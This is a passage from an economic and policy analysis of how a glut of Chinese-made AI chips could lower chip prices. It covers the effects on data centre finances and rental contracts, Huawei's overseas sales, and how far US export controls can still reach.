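But Patel replied to the slogan, "I don't know what fast timelines means", and said the United States could win without artificial general intelligence (AI that can do almost any intellectual work). Patel also warned that estimates for 2035 have very large errors.

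One way to define fast AI progress is that the important advances come before China mass-produces chips with its own EUV machines, perhaps between 2033 and 2035, or before a surplus of DUV-made chips, which could arrive a few years earlier. Rhodium Group reports that leading labs already use their models to speed up work on the next ones, which suggests fast progress.

Chip prices are more likely to collapse if AI improves slowly, because demand would disappoint just as new factories opened inside and outside China. If AI improves quickly, customers will probably keep buying every chip available, and extra output will lower prices less.

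### Would Chinese chips spread abroad?

Jensen Huang has warned for some time that Huawei will spread its AI technology abroad. In a talk at CSIS that Zuhair reports, Huang compared Huawei's plans for AI with its spread of 5G equipment and called them an AI "Belt and Road", after China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. The argument is that the company that arrives first gets developers to build on its technology and becomes difficult to remove. Huang concluded that Nvidia should compete for the Chinese market, because leaving it to Huawei would help Huawei everywhere else.

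Huang would profit from being allowed to sell in China, and has faced growing distrust in Washington. On 3 December 2026, senators of both parties questioned him about smuggled chips and Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

The warning still has some support. Nvidia told investors in August that its absence from China was helping competitors win customers and developers, and DeepSeek has released software that lets developers use the same code on Nvidia and Ascend chips. But Huawei put off the worldwide launch of its AI chips because it could not meet demand at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). Its recent offers in South Korea and overseas cloud services are small exceptions.

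Rhodium Group doubts that foreign markets will be open when China has chips to spare. Huawei's attempts to sell small numbers of Ascend chips in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia failed under American pressure, although Malaysia was considering the 910C again in September. The United States has made some trade deals conditional on its partners following its export controls, which it says Huawei's chips violate.

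If that pressure holds, China could be left with the stranded excess capacity that Rhodium warns of. Solar manufacturers that lost the American market could still sell to most other countries, but surplus AI chips could have fewer buyers, in which case prices would collapse mainly inside China. Rhodium expects the American approach to weaken over time because it relies on case-by-case pressure rather than rules agreed with allies.

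### Who could afford large-scale AI

If AI chips became cheaper, the cost of a data centre would fall by a smaller percentage than the chip price, because buyers would still pay for buildings, cooling, power supplies and networks. Going by Patel's figures, a data centre using 1 gigawatt costs roughly $37 billion to $48 billion. If each Nvidia chip and its share of the system use 2 kilowatts, the site holds 500,000 chips, which cost $20 billion at the B300's price of $40,000. Cutting the chip price by 80% would save $16 billion, or between a third and just over two-fifths of the total.

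Chinese chips would save buyers less because they use more electricity. Rhodium Group calculates that Huawei's 910C system needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's GB200 system for the same computing, so a buyer would need 2.5 gigawatts of data centers to match one gigawatt built with Nvidia's chips. If everything except the chips cost the same per gigawatt, those 2.5 gigawatts would cost $43 billion to $70 billion even with free chips. The real cost would probably be lower because Chinese suppliers could also undercut Nvidia on servers and networking equipment, but cheap chips alone would not attract many customers where power is scarce.

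Rhodium estimates that by 2030 China will have enough electricity for 280 gigawatts of data centres, more than twice the capacity it projects for the United States. Because Chinese chips are less efficient, that is equivalent to about 110 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Chinese companies would therefore be the first large group to benefit from a collapse in chip prices. Beijing wants AI devices, agents and applications to reach over 70% of the economy by 2027 and over 90% by 2030, and the shortage of chips is an obstacle.

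Outside China, governments and ordinary companies that run existing models would gain the most from cheaper chips. Chinese developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of many of their models, so anyone with suitable chips can run a copy. Rhodium reports that businesses already send routine work to these cheap models and save the most expensive American ones for difficult tasks. Cheaper chips would let more businesses run the Chinese models on their own premises.

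Training the most advanced models would remain expensive, because it takes tens of thousands of chips working together, and Huawei's chips are weakest at this kind of work. A collapse in chip prices would probably let many more organisations use good AI, but not many more could build the best models.

### Existing data centres and the debt behind them

Owners of existing data centres would lose money, but how much would depend on when they bought their chips and how they rent them out. Patel puts the full cost of an H100 at $1.40 an hour over five years, or about $61,000 if it runs all the time. A company that rented one out for $2 an hour during the first two years would earn about $35,000, and would then need an average of $1 an hour over the remaining three years to break even.

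| Rent in the last three years | Income in those years | Final profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2.40 an hour, the highest 2026 contract price | $63,000 | $37,000 profit |
| $1.00 an hour | $26,000 | Breaks even |
| $0.70 an hour, Patel's trend for 2027 | $18,000 | $8,000 loss |
| $0.35 an hour, half the trend | $9,000 | $17,000 loss |

In the collapse in the last row, the company loses 28% of what it spent. A company that bought its chips just before prices fell would lose much more, with no good years first. The investor Michael Burry has argued that companies should assume AI chips last three years or less, instead of the usual four or five. The 2026 shortage made that seem too pessimistic, since three-year-old chips were earning more than when they were new. A glut would make his estimate seem much more plausible.

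Long contracts protect the chips' owner from falling rents by moving the loss to the customer. OpenAI rents most of its computing on five-year deals, according to Patel. When rents rise, it pays less than its rivals. If rents collapsed, it would be stuck with the old price while newcomers paid far less, and it might try to renegotiate or fail to pay. In the second half of 2025, doubts that OpenAI could afford everything it had ordered unsettled credit markets and pushed down shares in Oracle and CoreWeave. The fear passed after OpenAI raised $110 billion, and the value of the chips had not changed during the episode.

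Lenders in Southeast Asia are already facing a small version of the problem. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report in *No Red Flags* that data centre operators with Chinese tenants have been trying to sell their Nvidia chips since the American rule on rented computing took effect, and that banks have paused loans for related projects. These operators can still find buyers elsewhere because chips are scarce. In a worldwide glut, owners would be competing for the same buyers, and chips would be worth least just when lenders needed to seize and sell them.

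Old chips would stay in use as prices fell. An owner who has already paid for a chip does better to rent it out cheaply than to switch it off, as long as the rent covers electricity and upkeep. If an owner went bankrupt, its chips would usually pass to a new owner with less debt, who could charge even less. Suntech's solar factories similarly kept running after its bankruptcy.

### What chip controls could still limit

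Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China despite American export controls. If all of them were H100s, each using 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the supporting equipment, that would be about 1.1 million chips, with more computing power than all the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so the actual computing power is probably higher.

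The controls still make a large difference at the top end. McGuire calculates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than its own factories could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029. A government that wants to train the most advanced models, or run millions of AI agents at once, needs more chips than smugglers could deliver without a struggle.

A price collapse caused by Chinese production would end most of this influence over China itself. The Chinese military could buy domestic chips, which would not need American licences. Washington could still try to limit new factories by restricting chipmaking tools, but it could not recall chips that Chinese factories had already made. Governments under American sanctions could also buy from China, unless Beijing refused them.

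A glut of Nvidia chips would lower prices and so reduce the reward for smuggling, but second-hand chips from failed data centres would be much harder to track than new ones from a factory. The tracking requirement before Congress might help with chips sold after it became law.

Chip controls do least to prevent dangerous uses that need little computing. Training a leading model may take tens of thousands of chips, but a small group can run a finished one on far fewer. Rhodium Group expects that within months China will have models that can find and exploit unknown software flaws on their own, as Anthropic's Mythos can. It thinks fear of such models is pushing Washington and Beijing towards shared rules on who may use them. Those rules could cover models kept on their developers' servers. But once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can withdraw the copies, and cheap chips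 would let many more people run them.
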